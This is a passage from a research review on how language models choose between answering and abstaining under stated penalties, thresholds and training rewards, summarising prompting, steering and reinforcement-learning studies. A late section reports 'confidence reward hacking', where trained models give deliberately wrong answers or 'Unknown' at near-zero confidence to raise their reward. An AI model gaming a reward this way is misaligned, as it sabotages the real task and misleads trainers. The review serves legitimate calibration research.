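GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 would have scored close to zero if they had answered every question or passed at random. With the rule in the prompt, they scored between 0.14 and 0.22, so they must have passed more often on questions they would have got wrong than on ones they would have got right.

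The comparison with no rule in the prompt separates the effect of the stated payoff from a model's usual habits. Without a rule, Claude Opus 4.5 got about 37% of the questions right, got 30% wrong and passed on the other third, while Grok 4 passed on only about 4%. The stated payoff raised Grok 4's score the most, by 0.20 points per question.

At L = 3 and L = 9, however, all four models scored below zero, so fewer than 75% of their answers were correct at L = 3 and fewer than 90% at L = 9. When Gemini 3 Pro guessed on every question, it got 71 out of 100 right and 29 wrong. Passing on just six of those 29 would have given it a positive score at L = 3.

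The negative scores could arise because a model raises its threshold too little as the reward for passing rises, or because it applies the correct threshold to a confidence that is too high. Kalai and colleagues attribute the scores to overconfidence, but they didn't measure confidence separately, so a threshold that is too low could also explain the scores.

In another test, each model answered every question twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and passed if they didn't. This raised the scores of all four models at L = 1, for example from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5 and from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro. It also helped at the higher penalties. Comparing two answers therefore revealed likely errors that the models didn't avoid by passing when they answered only once.

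### A stated threshold instead of points

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) left out the points and put the confidence threshold in the prompt. This tests only whether the model can compare its confidence with a given number. It isn't a full answer-or-pass bet, because the model doesn't have to work out how confident it should be before answering.

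They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model from the V3 family and Qwen3-Next 80B on 1,000 SimpleQA questions. They had made the questions multiple choice, with four options, at least one of them far-fetched. For example, the options for a question about who received a certain engineering award in 2010 include "Golden Gate". A model that doesn't know the answer can often rule out such an option, so its best guess should usually have more than a 25% chance of being right.

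The models first answered every question with no option to pass. Kumaran and colleagues took the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence, after rescaling it using another 1,000 questions to match accuracy more closely. In a separate step, they also asked each model to rate its answer on a ten-level scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Measuring confidence before introducing the option to pass prevents that option from influencing it.

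In the test of thresholds, the prompt told the model to choose an answer, rate its confidence in it, and give the answer only if the rating was above the threshold. Models passed more often as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o did not apply it accurately. On questions where its measured confidence was 80%, it was equally likely to answer or pass at a threshold of about 46%, instead of the 80% expected if it had followed the instruction.

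GPT-4o was therefore too cautious, the opposite of its error on GPQA. Some of the gap may come from the confidence measure, because the prompt told the model to act on its own rating, which may have been lower than the 80% that Kumaran and colleagues calculated from its output probabilities.

They also tested whether passes depend on confidence when the prompt gives no threshold. This prompt falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option and advised that it was "better to be safe than sorry". The number of passes under such a prompt is hard to interpret because, as Moon warns, inviting a model to pass can itself produce more passes. Which questions the model passed on is more informative. The confidence measured earlier predicted the passes much better than alternatives such as how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs and features of the question's text. Its effect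 was roughly ten times as large.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out of the analysis because it passed on only 4% of the questions. Their results therefore come from models that passed more often, and may not apply to one that almost always answers.

An experiment with Gemma tested whether the model's internal confidence affects how often it passes. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity on 25 questions where it strongly favoured an answer over passing, and on 25 where it favoured an answer only slightly. They then used the average difference between the two sets to shift its activity while it worked on 500 other questions. Shifting the activity towards the high-confidence pattern made the model pass less often, and shifting it the other way made it pass more often.

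This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't fully isolate confidence. The researchers had selected the questions by how far the best answer led the pass option, so the difference in activity may partly represent an inclination to pass. They found that the effect worked mainly by shifting probability between the answers and the pass, which would also happen if they had directly altered the inclination to pass.

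A model's passes can depend on its confidence without depending on the penalty, as in the earlier example of a model with a fixed probability for "pass".

### Why the results differ

| Study | Questions | What varied in the prompt | Effect on passing | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* | GPQA | Points for right and wrong answers | Small, except for Claude | Too few passes at high penalties |
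| Wang and colleagues | Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K | Penalty for a wrong answer | Almost none | Too few passes at high penalties |
| Kalai and colleagues | SimpleQA, open answers | Reward for passing | Clear increase | Scores below zero at L = 3 and 9 |
| Kumaran and colleagues | SimpleQA, four options | Threshold | Clear increase | Too many passes by GPT-4o |

Question difficulty doesn't explain the pattern. Models should pass more often on harder questions, but they rarely passed on Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of these sets. The kind of question may matter more. Both studies that found a clear response to the penalty used SimpleQA, where a model usually has to recall a single fact. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam often require several steps of reasoning, and a model that has just written out a solution may be more likely to submit it. None of the four studies tested this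 by using the same payoff prompt on both kinds of question.

Whether a study asked the model to state its confidence doesn't explain the pattern either. Wang and colleagues and Kumaran and colleagues both asked, but Wang's group found almost no response to the penalty, while Kumaran's found a clear response to the threshold. The other two studies didn't ask in these tests, and their results also differ from each other.

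A better explanation is that the prompts differ in how much they leave the model to work out. A reward of 0.75 for passing shows the model the 75% threshold, and Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold outright. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, the model has to calculate the 75% itself. The change in how often models passed was clear in the two studies that showed the threshold and mostly weak in the two that gave only the points for right and wrong answers.

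In a small comparison, Kalai and colleagues found similar performance with penalties and with rewards, which seems to count against this. But their example of a penalty rule also advises the model to abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be correct, so a model given that rule doesn't have to work out the threshold from the points. A direct test would give one model the same questions with only the points, with only the threshold, and with both. None of the four studies did this.

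Differences between models account for some of the variation. With the same prompt and questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed on 42% of questions at the most extreme payoff, while GPT-4o passed on 7%. Kalai and colleagues also tested developers' leading models, while RiskEval included several smaller versions, such as GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The same model can behave very differently from one study to another. GPT-4o passed on only 6% of GPQA questions when a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, but it passed too readily on SimpleQA when given a threshold. GPT-5-mini passed on most SimpleQA questions even with no rule in the prompt, but it barely responded to the penalties in RiskEval. If a model's pass rate stays flat as penalties rise in one test, that therefore doesn't show that the model has a fixed habit of answering.

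The newest model in the four studies is Gemini 3 Flash, which Google released in December 2025, so the studies don't show how models released in 2026 respond to the stakes.

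## Why models depart from the break-even rule

A model that follows the break-even rule estimates the probability p that its answer is correct, compares p with the break-even accuracy t, and answers or passes accordingly. The estimate, the comparison and the action can each go wrong. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right on a question with the Canberra payoffs. It should pass, but it answers. The table gives three possible causes.

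| Faulty step | Estimate of p | Threshold applied | Result of the comparison | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 80% | 67% | answer | answer |
| Comparison | 50% | 40% | answer | answer |
| Action | 50% | 67% | pass | answer |

The reply is the same in every row, so a wrong choice can't show which step failed. A model that answers at every penalty, as most did in RiskEval, could have any of these faults. The remedy depends on the cause, because better calibration would correct the estimate but wouldn't help a model that applies the wrong threshold.

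A correct choice doesn't prove that the steps worked either, because errors can cancel. If a model's true chance of being correct is 60% but it estimates 80% and applies a threshold of 90%, it still makes the right choice by passing.

The three steps describe what a correct choice requires, but a model doesn't have to carry them out one after another. Kumaran and colleagues similarly distinguish confidence from the policy that acts on it, without claiming that the network computes the two separately. Researchers can still test each step separately. To test the estimate, they measure confidence when the model can't pass and check it against the results. To test the comparison, they tell the model the probability. To test the action, they change the model's confidence and see whether it passes more or less often.

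### The estimate

A good estimate is calibrated and ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Models do better at the ranking. Kumaran and colleagues found that, in a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer from GPT-4o, the correct answer had the higher output probability about 90% of the time. But the raw probabilities were much too extreme. The researchers had to flatten them enough to turn 99% into about 75% on a two-option question. After this correction, confidence differed from accuracy by only 4.6 percentage points on average.

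P(True) has the same weakness in smaller models. In Moon's 12 main models, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters, it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one in 66% to 83% of pairs. But when Moon answered only the questions whose raw P(True) was above 0.75 and passed on the rest for a reward of 0.75 each, the average score was 0.65, lower than the 0.75 from always passing.

Verbal confidence was even less useful in these models. Nine of the 12 gave a confidence of 90% or more for at least 84% of their answers, although none of the 12 got more than 61% right when required to answer every question. If a model gives nearly the same figure for every answer, no threshold on that figure can separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

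Calibration also depends on the questions. Across all penalties, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5-nano's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 47 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam but only 9 on GPQA Diamond. Among the ten models, the gap ranged from 47 to 85 points on Humanity's Last Exam and from 6 to 54 on GPQA Diamond.

GPT-5-nano kept answering Humanity's Last Exam questions at penalties of 10 or more, even though its average stated confidence of 51% was far below the break-even thresholds. Overconfidence can make a model answer too often, but it doesn't explain this case. Either the model failed at a step after estimating its confidence, or its stated confidence wasn't the confidence it acted on, a possibility that Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

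### The comparison with the probability supplied

The gamble with four boxes required no estimate, but it was an easy case. Moon ran a harder test on 50 questions. He showed the model its own forced answer, a probability that this answer was correct, and the threshold, then asked whether it would give the answer or abstain. The supplied probability took seven values from 20% to 95%, and the threshold was 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9.

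If the supplied probability is 80%, a model that follows the rule gives the answer at t = 0.5 and passes at t = 0.9. If it is 95%, the model gives the answer at both thresholds, and if it is 20%, it passes at both. Moon measured how far the probability of giving the answer dropped when t rose from 0.5 to 0.9:

responsiveness = average drop at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% − average drop at 20%, 40% and 95%.

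The subtraction removes any general tendency to pass more at a higher threshold. A model that follows the rule scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 models averaged 0.037.

A model can score low without ignoring the threshold, because the measure also penalizes gradual responses. The model in the earlier example, whose odds of answering equal its odds of being right divided by L, would score only 0.22, although its effective thresholds are exactly right. Moon therefore also estimated the supplied probability at which each model was equally likely to answer or pass. As the stated threshold rose from 50% to 75% to 90%, this point rose from 55% to 64% to 68% for the finished version of OLMo 3, but fell from 11% to 7% to 5% for the finished version of Tulu 3. The Tulu 3 figures are extrapolations below the lowest probability that Moon supplied, but the model's response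 was clearly in the wrong direction.

The test doesn't fully isolate the comparison, because the models could still use their own opinion of the answer. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own P(True) about as much weight as the supplied probability. In a version without any question or answer, average responsiveness rose to 0.182. The finished Tulu 3 rose from 0.05 to 0.48, so it could partly apply a threshold when it had no answer to judge. OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the supplied probability in both versions but still responded weakly, which suggests that it failed at the comparison itself.

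Two larger models did better. With the question in view, Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31, though Moon tested them on only 20 questions each. This ability barely affected their choices about ordinary questions. When the prompt limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain", Qwen3-14B passed 63% of the time at t = 0.5 and 66% at t = 0.9, while Phi-4 passed 38% and 41% of the time.

Qwen3-14B's stated confidence doesn't explain its passes. It stated at least 90% confidence in 87% of its forced answers, so at t = 0.5 it should have answered at least 87% of the questions, but it answered 37%. The model could respond to a number in the prompt, but it didn't respond to its own stated confidence in the same way.

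GPT-4o also departed from a stated threshold in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues. Moon points out that it passed on 47% of the questions when the threshold was 10%. With four options, consistent estimates must give at least one option a probability of 25% or more, so they could not justify a pass at that threshold. The prompt described passing as a request for advice from an "oracle" model, so GPT-4o may have passed to get help rather than because its confidence was too low.

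### Separate prompts for the three steps

A model that is told its probability of being correct doesn't have to estimate it. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* kept the estimate but split the work into three prompts. The first asked the model to answer the question, the second asked how likely that answer was to be correct, and the third asked it to choose between answering and passing, given that confidence and the payoffs. For comparison, the researchers also put the same steps into a single prompt. The table shows the average scores of six models when a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 8 and a pass earned 0. MedQA is a set of questions from medical licensing exams.

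| Prompt | MedQA | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff stated, no steps | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 |
| Steps in one prompt | −0.60 | −0.39 | −3.43 |
| A separate prompt for each step | −0.16 | +0.01 | −1.31 |

Listing the steps made almost no difference, but separating them raised the scores considerably. The reasoning models also improved on GPQA, o3-mini from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1 from −1.41 to −0.23. All these GPQA scores are still below 0, so the models could have gained just by passing more often, without getting better at choosing which questions to answer.

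Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on MMLU do show better choices. Its average started at about 0, a level that random passes would not change. Stating the payoff raised it to 0.12, and separate prompts then raised it to 0.31.

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* suggests that separate prompts help because models then calculate the expected scores. The researchers had a language model check the replies for such calculations. On GPQA, an average of 9% of replies contained one when the steps were in one prompt, compared with 50% when the prompts were separate. In one sampled reply without a calculation, a model with 95% confidence argued that the possible loss of 8 points outweighed the possible gain, although answering would have gained 0.55 points on average.

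Explicit calculation can't be the whole explanation. With separate prompts, GPT-4o mini showed an explicit calculation in only 10% of its replies, but its GPQA score still rose from −4.33 to −0.97.

GPT-4o's GPQA scores show how a poor confidence estimate can lead to bad bets even when the model compares it correctly with the break-even threshold. With separate prompts, GPT-4o calculated expected scores in 98% of its replies. It averaged −0.05 points when a wrong answer lost 8 points, but −1.12 when a wrong answer lost 4. It probably passed on nearly every question at the higher penalty and answered most questions at the lower one. This would happen if most of its stated confidences lay between 80%, the threshold for the lower penalty, and 89%, the threshold for the higher one. Its answers were right only about half the time, so even a correct comparison would have led it to answer too often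 at the lower penalty.

A small change to the second prompt suggests that the confidence estimate matters. The model's confidence was better calibrated when this prompt showed it only the letter of its answer, without the reasoning behind it. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the better-calibrated version also had a higher final score.

Separate prompts lowered the scores when the penalty for errors was small, apparently because the models still passed on some questions. With 4 points for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the models' average score on GPQA fell from 0.34 to 0.30.

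### Whether confidence drives the choice

A model could accurately estimate its chance of being correct and still not use that estimate when choosing whether to answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that when the prompt offered a pass without stating a threshold, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or pass at a measured confidence of about 77%. A pass was about 12 percentage points less likely for each further 10 points of confidence. This relation could still arise if something else affected both the measured confidence and the choice to pass.

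The causal evidence comes from a single model, Gemma 3 27B, because the experiment required access to the model's internal activity. The researchers shifted this activity towards the pattern seen on high-confidence or low-confidence questions. Gemma passed on 66.5% of the questions with the strongest shift towards low confidence, and on 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence.

They then estimated how much of this effect came from a change in confidence and how much from a change in the rule for acting on it. They measured the change in confidence as the rise in the probability of the best answer minus the rise in the probability of the pass. To measure the change in the rule, they compared how likely Gemma was to pass at the same confidence with and without the shift. The change in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect and the change in the rule for 26%. But the confidence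 measure includes the probability of the pass itself, so the earlier doubt about whether the shift isolated confidence remains.

The shift changed how often Gemma passed much more than how well it chose which questions to answer. When it answered a third of the questions, 59% of its answers were right, compared with 54% when it answered 93% of them. The additional answers were therefore right about 51% of the time, not much below 59%.

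Gemma's results also show that a model's choice to answer or pass can depend on its confidence even if the model doesn't properly compare that confidence with the threshold. When given the prompt that stated a threshold to GPT-4o, Gemma passed on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had to test 20 rewordings and choose one that Gemma responded to.

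### A threshold outside the model

A researcher or developer can use a short program to decide when to pass. The model answers every question, and the program counts an answer as a pass if the model's confidence is below t. Coverage then can't rise as the penalty rises, but the score still depends on the model's confidence estimate.

Wang and colleagues applied this method to the confidence models stated in RiskEval. They divided each average score by 1 + L, as they did with regret. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 or more, applying the threshold raised this normalized score by 0.31 to 0.69. All ten models still scored below 0, so each would have done better by always passing.

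The size of the gain is also a poor measure of the quality of a model's confidence. GPT-5-nano had the largest gain, from −0.688 to −0.004, but its stated confidence was below the threshold on almost every question, so the program passed almost every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash stated 85% confidence on average and gained the least, from −0.775 to −0.462, because its confidence was above the threshold on many questions it got wrong. The results on GPQA Diamond are better evidence that the method can help. GPT-5-nano's score there, averaged over all penalties, rose from 0.16 to 0.26, which it couldn't have reached by always passing.

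Moon applied an outside threshold to recalibrated P(True). The table compares this method with the models' own choices when the prompt allowed only an answer or "I abstain". Gains are in points per question over always passing, where a pass earns t and a correct answer earns 1. The last column is for a policy that answers exactly the questions on which the forced answer is right.

| Threshold t | Answered, outside threshold | Gain | Answered, own choices | Gain | Gain with perfect selection |
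|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | +0.092 | 7% | +0.025 | +0.237 |
| 0.75 | 17% | +0.012 | 9% | +0.008 | +0.119 |
| 0.9 | 4% | +0.001 | 8% | −0.005 | +0.047 |

The outside threshold was clearly better only at t = 0.5, probably because it led to more answers. Moon also compared the accuracy of the forced answers on the questions the model had chosen to answer with their accuracy on the same number of questions with the highest P(True). There was no clear difference at any threshold.

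The recalibration in these results used known answers to the same set of questions. When Moon recalibrated P(True) on TriviaQA's trivia questions and applied it to PopQA, which includes questions about obscure subjects, the threshold of 0.75 let through 29% of the answers. Only about half of those can have been right, and the average score was 0.066 points per question lower than from always passing. When the recalibration went from PopQA to TriviaQA instead, the threshold was conservative and the score was slightly higher than from always passing. Recalibration doesn't change how P(True) ranks the answers, so the transfer to PopQA failed because a given P(True) meant a lower chance of being right there than on TriviaQA.

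The number of known answers used for recalibration also matters. For the finished OLMo 3, recalibrating with 100 known answers still left the score at t = 0.75 below the score for always passing, but recalibrating with 200 put it above.

### What the bet adds to a confidence score

If a program applies the threshold, its choice to answer or pass adds no information about confidence, because the confidence score already determines the choice. The payoff can still be used to evaluate the score. For example, a researcher can apply the threshold to verbal confidence and to P(True) on the same set of questions, then compare which earns more points at the penalty that matters to the user.

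A model's choice to answer or pass measures whether it uses its confidence, which a confidence score alone can't show. Qwen3-14B passes on most questions when the prompt names passing as an option, although its high stated confidence would suggest that it answers most of them. This matters to anyone who plans to let a model decide when to answer.

The choice to pass may also depend on information that the confidence score misses, whether that score is P(True) or a stated percentage. Kumaran and colleagues found that verbal confidence helped to predict passes in all four models they analysed, even after they accounted for the output probabilities. The models' internal activity contained further information about confidence that neither measure captured.

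To test whether a model's choices to answer or pass add information to its confidence score, a researcher can compare questions with the same score, much as Kiani and Shadlen compared trials of the same difficulty. Suppose a model is forced to answer 100 questions, and its recalibrated P(True) is 0.7 for each answer. In the bet, it answers 50 of these questions and passes on the other 50. If its forced answers were right on 80% of the questions it chose to answer and 60% of those it passed on, its choices add information about which answers are right. If both figures are 70%, the choices add no such information beyond P(True).

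## Training models on answer-or-pass rewards

Points used as rewards in reinforcement learning change the model itself, unlike points stated in a prompt. The model gives several replies to a question, a grader scores each one, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The model can therefore learn to pass even if no prompt mentions the points.

A training reward implies a threshold for answering, as a stated payoff does. TruthRL, a training method that Wei and colleagues published in 2025, gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a pass and −1 for a wrong answer. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *TIAR* that the break-even accuracy under this reward is one half. A penalty of 2 for a wrong answer would raise it to two-thirds. Like any bet with equal gains and losses, TruthRL's reward gives a model no reason to pass on yes-or-no questions.

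### How the points change the model

TruthRL uses a training algorithm called GRPO, which compares a group of replies to the same question. GRPO calculates each reply's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the reply's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes similar replies more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

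Suppose a group of eight replies contains two right answers, four wrong ones and two passes. With TruthRL's rewards, the average is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83. The advantages are +1.51 for a right answer, +0.30 for a pass and −0.90 for a wrong answer. The training encourages passing on this question but encourages the right answer more.

The size of the penalty has no effect on the advantages in a group without any passes, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. If six replies are right and two are wrong, the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73 whether the penalty is 1 or 100. A model that almost never passes at the start therefore learns little about the size of the penalty from this kind of training.

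### Collapse into always passing

Training can also make a model pass on everything. Suppose a model gets 40% of its answers right and the penalty is 2. Its answers lose 0.8 points on average, so until it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, passing more often raises its reward almost regardless of which questions it passes on. If all eight replies are passes, they all earn 0 and have an advantage of 0, so the rewards can't train the model to start answering again.

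Che and colleagues (2026) studied this collapse in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*. The reward gradient is the learning signal from the points. The KL anchor penalizes the model during training for moving too far from its original behaviour. If it still worked, this penalty might pull the model back towards answering.

The average reward can hide the problem. In the example, it rises from −0.8 to 0 as the model stops answering, which looks like progress, so researchers also need to check coverage.

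### What a model trained at one penalty reveals

Suppose a model trained at a penalty of 2 has learned to answer when p is above two-thirds and pass when it is below. If a researcher then states a penalty of 9 in the prompt, the model should pass at p = 0.75, because answering would lose 1.5 points on average. But it will probably still answer, because its training never rewarded it for using a penalty stated in the prompt. The researcher therefore has to interpret its choices using the penalty it was trained on.

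One advantage of training over prompting for measurement is that it can correct a model's attitude to risk. A loss-averse model passes on some questions where answering would gain points on average. Training at the Canberra payoff rewards those answers, making them more likely. If the training succeeds, the model's confidence threshold for answering moves to two-thirds, and the researcher doesn't have to estimate how heavily the model weighs losses.

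A model can earn answer-or-pass rewards without judging each answer. If it gets 90% of algebra questions right and 40% of geometry questions, it can raise its score by passing on all geometry. A pass would then show that the question was about geometry, even if the model could have solved it. Researchers therefore still need to test whether the model is relying on visible difficulty after training.

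Training also makes p harder to bracket. A researcher could train four models at penalties of 1, 2, 4 and 9 and give them all the same question. If the second model answers and the third passes, the results don't show that a single p lies between 2/3 and 4/5, because training may have changed how likely each model is to get the question right.

### One model per penalty or one model for all

A single model that responded to the stated penalty would avoid this problem. Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate models, each for one penalty, and also a single model that was told the penalty. The single model responded only weakly to the penalty. Moon notes that the separate models did better at high penalties than a threshold applied outside the model. However, using them meant switching models whenever the penalty changed.

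Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. For each problem they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1. The prompt stated t and the matching penalty for a wrong answer, t/(1 − t), which the reward also used.

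They tested the model on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. How often it passed hardly depended on the threshold in the prompt. It passed too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer has no penalty, and it still gave some wrong answers at t = 1. The prompt stated the threshold, so difficulty calculating it can't explain the failure.

Wu and colleagues suggest that changing the threshold at random made the training signal too noisy. Their use of GRPO in these runs may also have contributed, since it compares responses within a group, and a group without passes carries no information about the penalty. The runs were preliminary and lasted 60 training steps, so they don't show that longer training would fail too.

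### A reward for passing that depends on difficulty

Pan and colleagues kept TruthRL's rewards but changed how strongly the training encourages passing on each question. They first calculate a, the share of right answers among the replies that attempt the question, and then derive a reward of 1 − 2a for passing. A pass would earn +0.5 instead of 0 when a quarter of the attempts are right, and −0.5 when three-quarters are right.

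This leaves the break-even point at 50%. Answering has an expected reward of 2a − 1, compared with 1 − 2a for passing, so answering is better only when a is above one half. However, making the wrong choice now loses twice as much expected reward.

Raising the reward for passing on hard questions also raised the group's average reward, which reduced the advantage of the rare right answers. The final method, TIAR, therefore calculates the advantages with TruthRL's rewards and then adds 1 − 2a to the advantage of each pass. In the earlier group of eight, two of the six attempts were right, so a is 1/3 and the advantage of a pass rises from 0.30 to 0.63. The other advantages stay the same.

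Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 656 factual questions. They tested the models on AbstentionBench, which includes questions with false premises, missing context or no known answer. The main measure, F1, rises when a model passes on such questions and falls when it passes needlessly.

With Llama, TIAR had a higher F1 than TruthRL on 17 of 31 datasets. If each comparison were a coin toss, TIAR would win at least 17 about 36% of the time. On six representative datasets, one from each category, TIAR had or tied for the highest F1 of five training methods on two datasets with Llama and three with Qwen. Each result comes from one training run, so the evidence that TIAR improves on TruthRL is weak. The tests also didn't vary the payoff, so they don't show whether the models passed when their confidence was below 50%.

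### Rewards for stated confidence

Some training methods reward a model based on its stated confidence and let a program decide when to pass. After their first approach failed, Wu and colleagues had the model give a probability c with each answer. The reward was the average payoff over bets at all thresholds, which equals 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. A program then counted an answer as a pass if c was below the threshold.

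Wu and colleagues tested the trained model on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The table shows points per question, calculated from their reported accuracy figures. A right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and a pass 0.

| Model | Accuracy | Score if it answers everything | Score if it passes below 50% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, original | 29% | −0.42 | −0.37 |
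| Trained on correctness only | 36% | −0.28 | −0.25 |
| Trained on stated confidence | 40% | −0.21 | +0.18 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | +0.36 | +0.40 |

GPT-5 scored highest because it solved the most problems, but passing added only 0.04 points per question to its score, compared with 0.39 for the small model trained on stated confidence. Training the small model on correctness alone made it more accurate, but passing then added only 0.03 points.

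The skill transferred only partly to SimpleQA's factual questions. The model trained on stated confidence answered 6% of these correctly, about the same as the original. Under the same rule of passing below 50% confidence, it scored −0.40, compared with −0.80 for the original. Its stated confidence was more useful than the original's but still far too high, since always passing would have scored 0.

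Wu and colleagues trained a model only on correctness using PPO, an algorithm in which a second network, the critic, predicts the reward. Using the critic's prediction as the model's confidence did equally well on the mathematics problems in BeyondAIME, with a score of +0.18. On SimpleQA, the score fell to −0.73.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni and colleagues, 2026) also treats stated confidence as a bet, but uses a logarithmic reward. In the basic form, a model that states confidence c receives ln(c) if it is right and ln(1 − c) if it is wrong. Both rewards are negative, so the best possible reward is just below 0.

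| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 80% | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −4.61 |

Raising the stated confidence from 80% to 99% gains 0.21 points if the answer is right and loses 3.00 if it is wrong. This is an answer-or-pass bet with a break-even accuracy of about 93%. The method clips the reward because a wrong answer at 100% confidence would otherwise have an infinite penalty. Tan and colleagues point out that the method doesn't also train the model to answer correctly. This matters because a logarithmic reward can favour wrong answers if it affects which answer the model chooses.

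### Confidence rewards that favour wrong answers

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right and states 70% confidence. Its expected logarithmic reward is −0.61. It could get a higher reward, close to 0, by giving an answer that is almost certainly wrong and stating almost 0% confidence. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, because the stated confidence is accurate but the answer is deliberately bad. Answering "I don't know" with 0% confidence also earns the higher reward if the grader counts that answer as wrong.

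The Brier score has the same fault when it is the whole reward. A model that honestly reports 70% confidence has an expected reward of −0.21, which is again worse than being wrong on purpose. Adding one point for a correct answer raises this to +0.49 and removes the fault. But if the Brier score counts double, one point isn't enough for hard questions. A model with a 30% chance of being right then has an expected reward of −0.12 if it tries and 0 if it is deliberately wrong. Trying is better only when the model's chance of being right is above one half.

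Tan and colleagues prove a general condition for rewards that never favour a deliberately wrong answer and give no reason to misstate confidence. Every such reward is equivalent to a weighted collection of answer-or-pass bets plus a fixed amount that depends on whether the answer is right. That amount must be at least as large for a right answer as for a wrong one. The Brier score alone fails this condition because, at 0% confidence, a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0.

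The researchers tested the prediction on three small models. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on questions about supplied documents, after they removed two documents from each set at random.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53% | 23% | 10% |
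| Correctness plus logarithmic reward | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Logarithmic reward only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the Brier score halved accuracy on hard questions but lowered it by only a sixth on easy ones. The theory predicts this difference, because answering wrongly on purpose increases the expected reward only when the chance of success is low. In some cases the model replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

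A model doesn't always exploit such a reward. Doubling the Brier score left accuracy almost unchanged on BigMath, another of the datasets, but accuracy fell to about zero on DeepMath-103K.

A reward that never favours a wrong answer can also train badly. Tan and colleagues included one such reward, obtained by weighting all error-penalty bets equally. Accuracy on easy DeepMath-103K questions was 33% with this reward and 53% with a reward for correctness only.

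The weighting of the bets also affects whether a model tends to be overconfident or underconfident. At a true probability of 70%, the equally weighted error-penalty reward falls by 0.13 on average if the model states 90%, but by only 0.05 if it states 50%. The Brier score penalizes both errors equally. In most of the experiments, models were less overconfident when the reward penalized overconfidence more heavily, and they were most overconfident after training on correctness alone.

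### Training on examples of good choices

Moon used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate target replies instead of rewarding it. He trained the finished OLMo 3 7B on 2,276 trivia questions with stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The target was the model's own answer if its recalibrated P(True) was above the threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise. He also included examples to train it to answer every question when the prompt contained no rule or an instruction never to pass.

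He then tested it at thresholds he hadn't used in training. The result was poor, so he trained another version on thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table shows the share of questions each version answered and the share it would have answered if a program had applied the threshold to recalibrated P(True).

| Stated threshold | Trained at two thresholds | Trained at four thresholds | Outside threshold |
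|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 64% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 19% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The version trained at two thresholds answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, although it should have answered more at the less strict threshold. Moon suggests that the model failed to interpolate between its two trained thresholds. Only 3.3% of its training examples at 0.9 had an answer as the target, so it learned to pass almost always at that threshold.

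In the version with four thresholds, coverage fell steadily as the threshold rose. The model scored higher than always passing at 0.4 and 0.6, which were new to this version, but only matched always passing at 0.75. It also failed a stricter test that Moon had set in advance, because at thresholds it hadn't seen, its choices never matched the outside threshold for the stated value better than the one for a neighbouring trained value. This version also had 50% more training examples, so the improvement may not come only from the extra thresholds.

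Small changes in wording undid the training. At a threshold of 0.75, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the first version's coverage from 1% to 93–94% across three training runs, and the second version's from about 6% to 93%. The same instruction had raised the untrained model's coverage from 38% to 97%, so it seems to have restored the model's tendency to answer.

Stating points instead of a threshold also failed. When Moon gave the first version penalties of 1, 3 and 4 points, it answered 32% to 42% of the questions, and no fewer at the highest penalty than at the lowest. It had learned to pass in response to particular wording and didn't apply what it had learned to an equivalent payoff stated in points.

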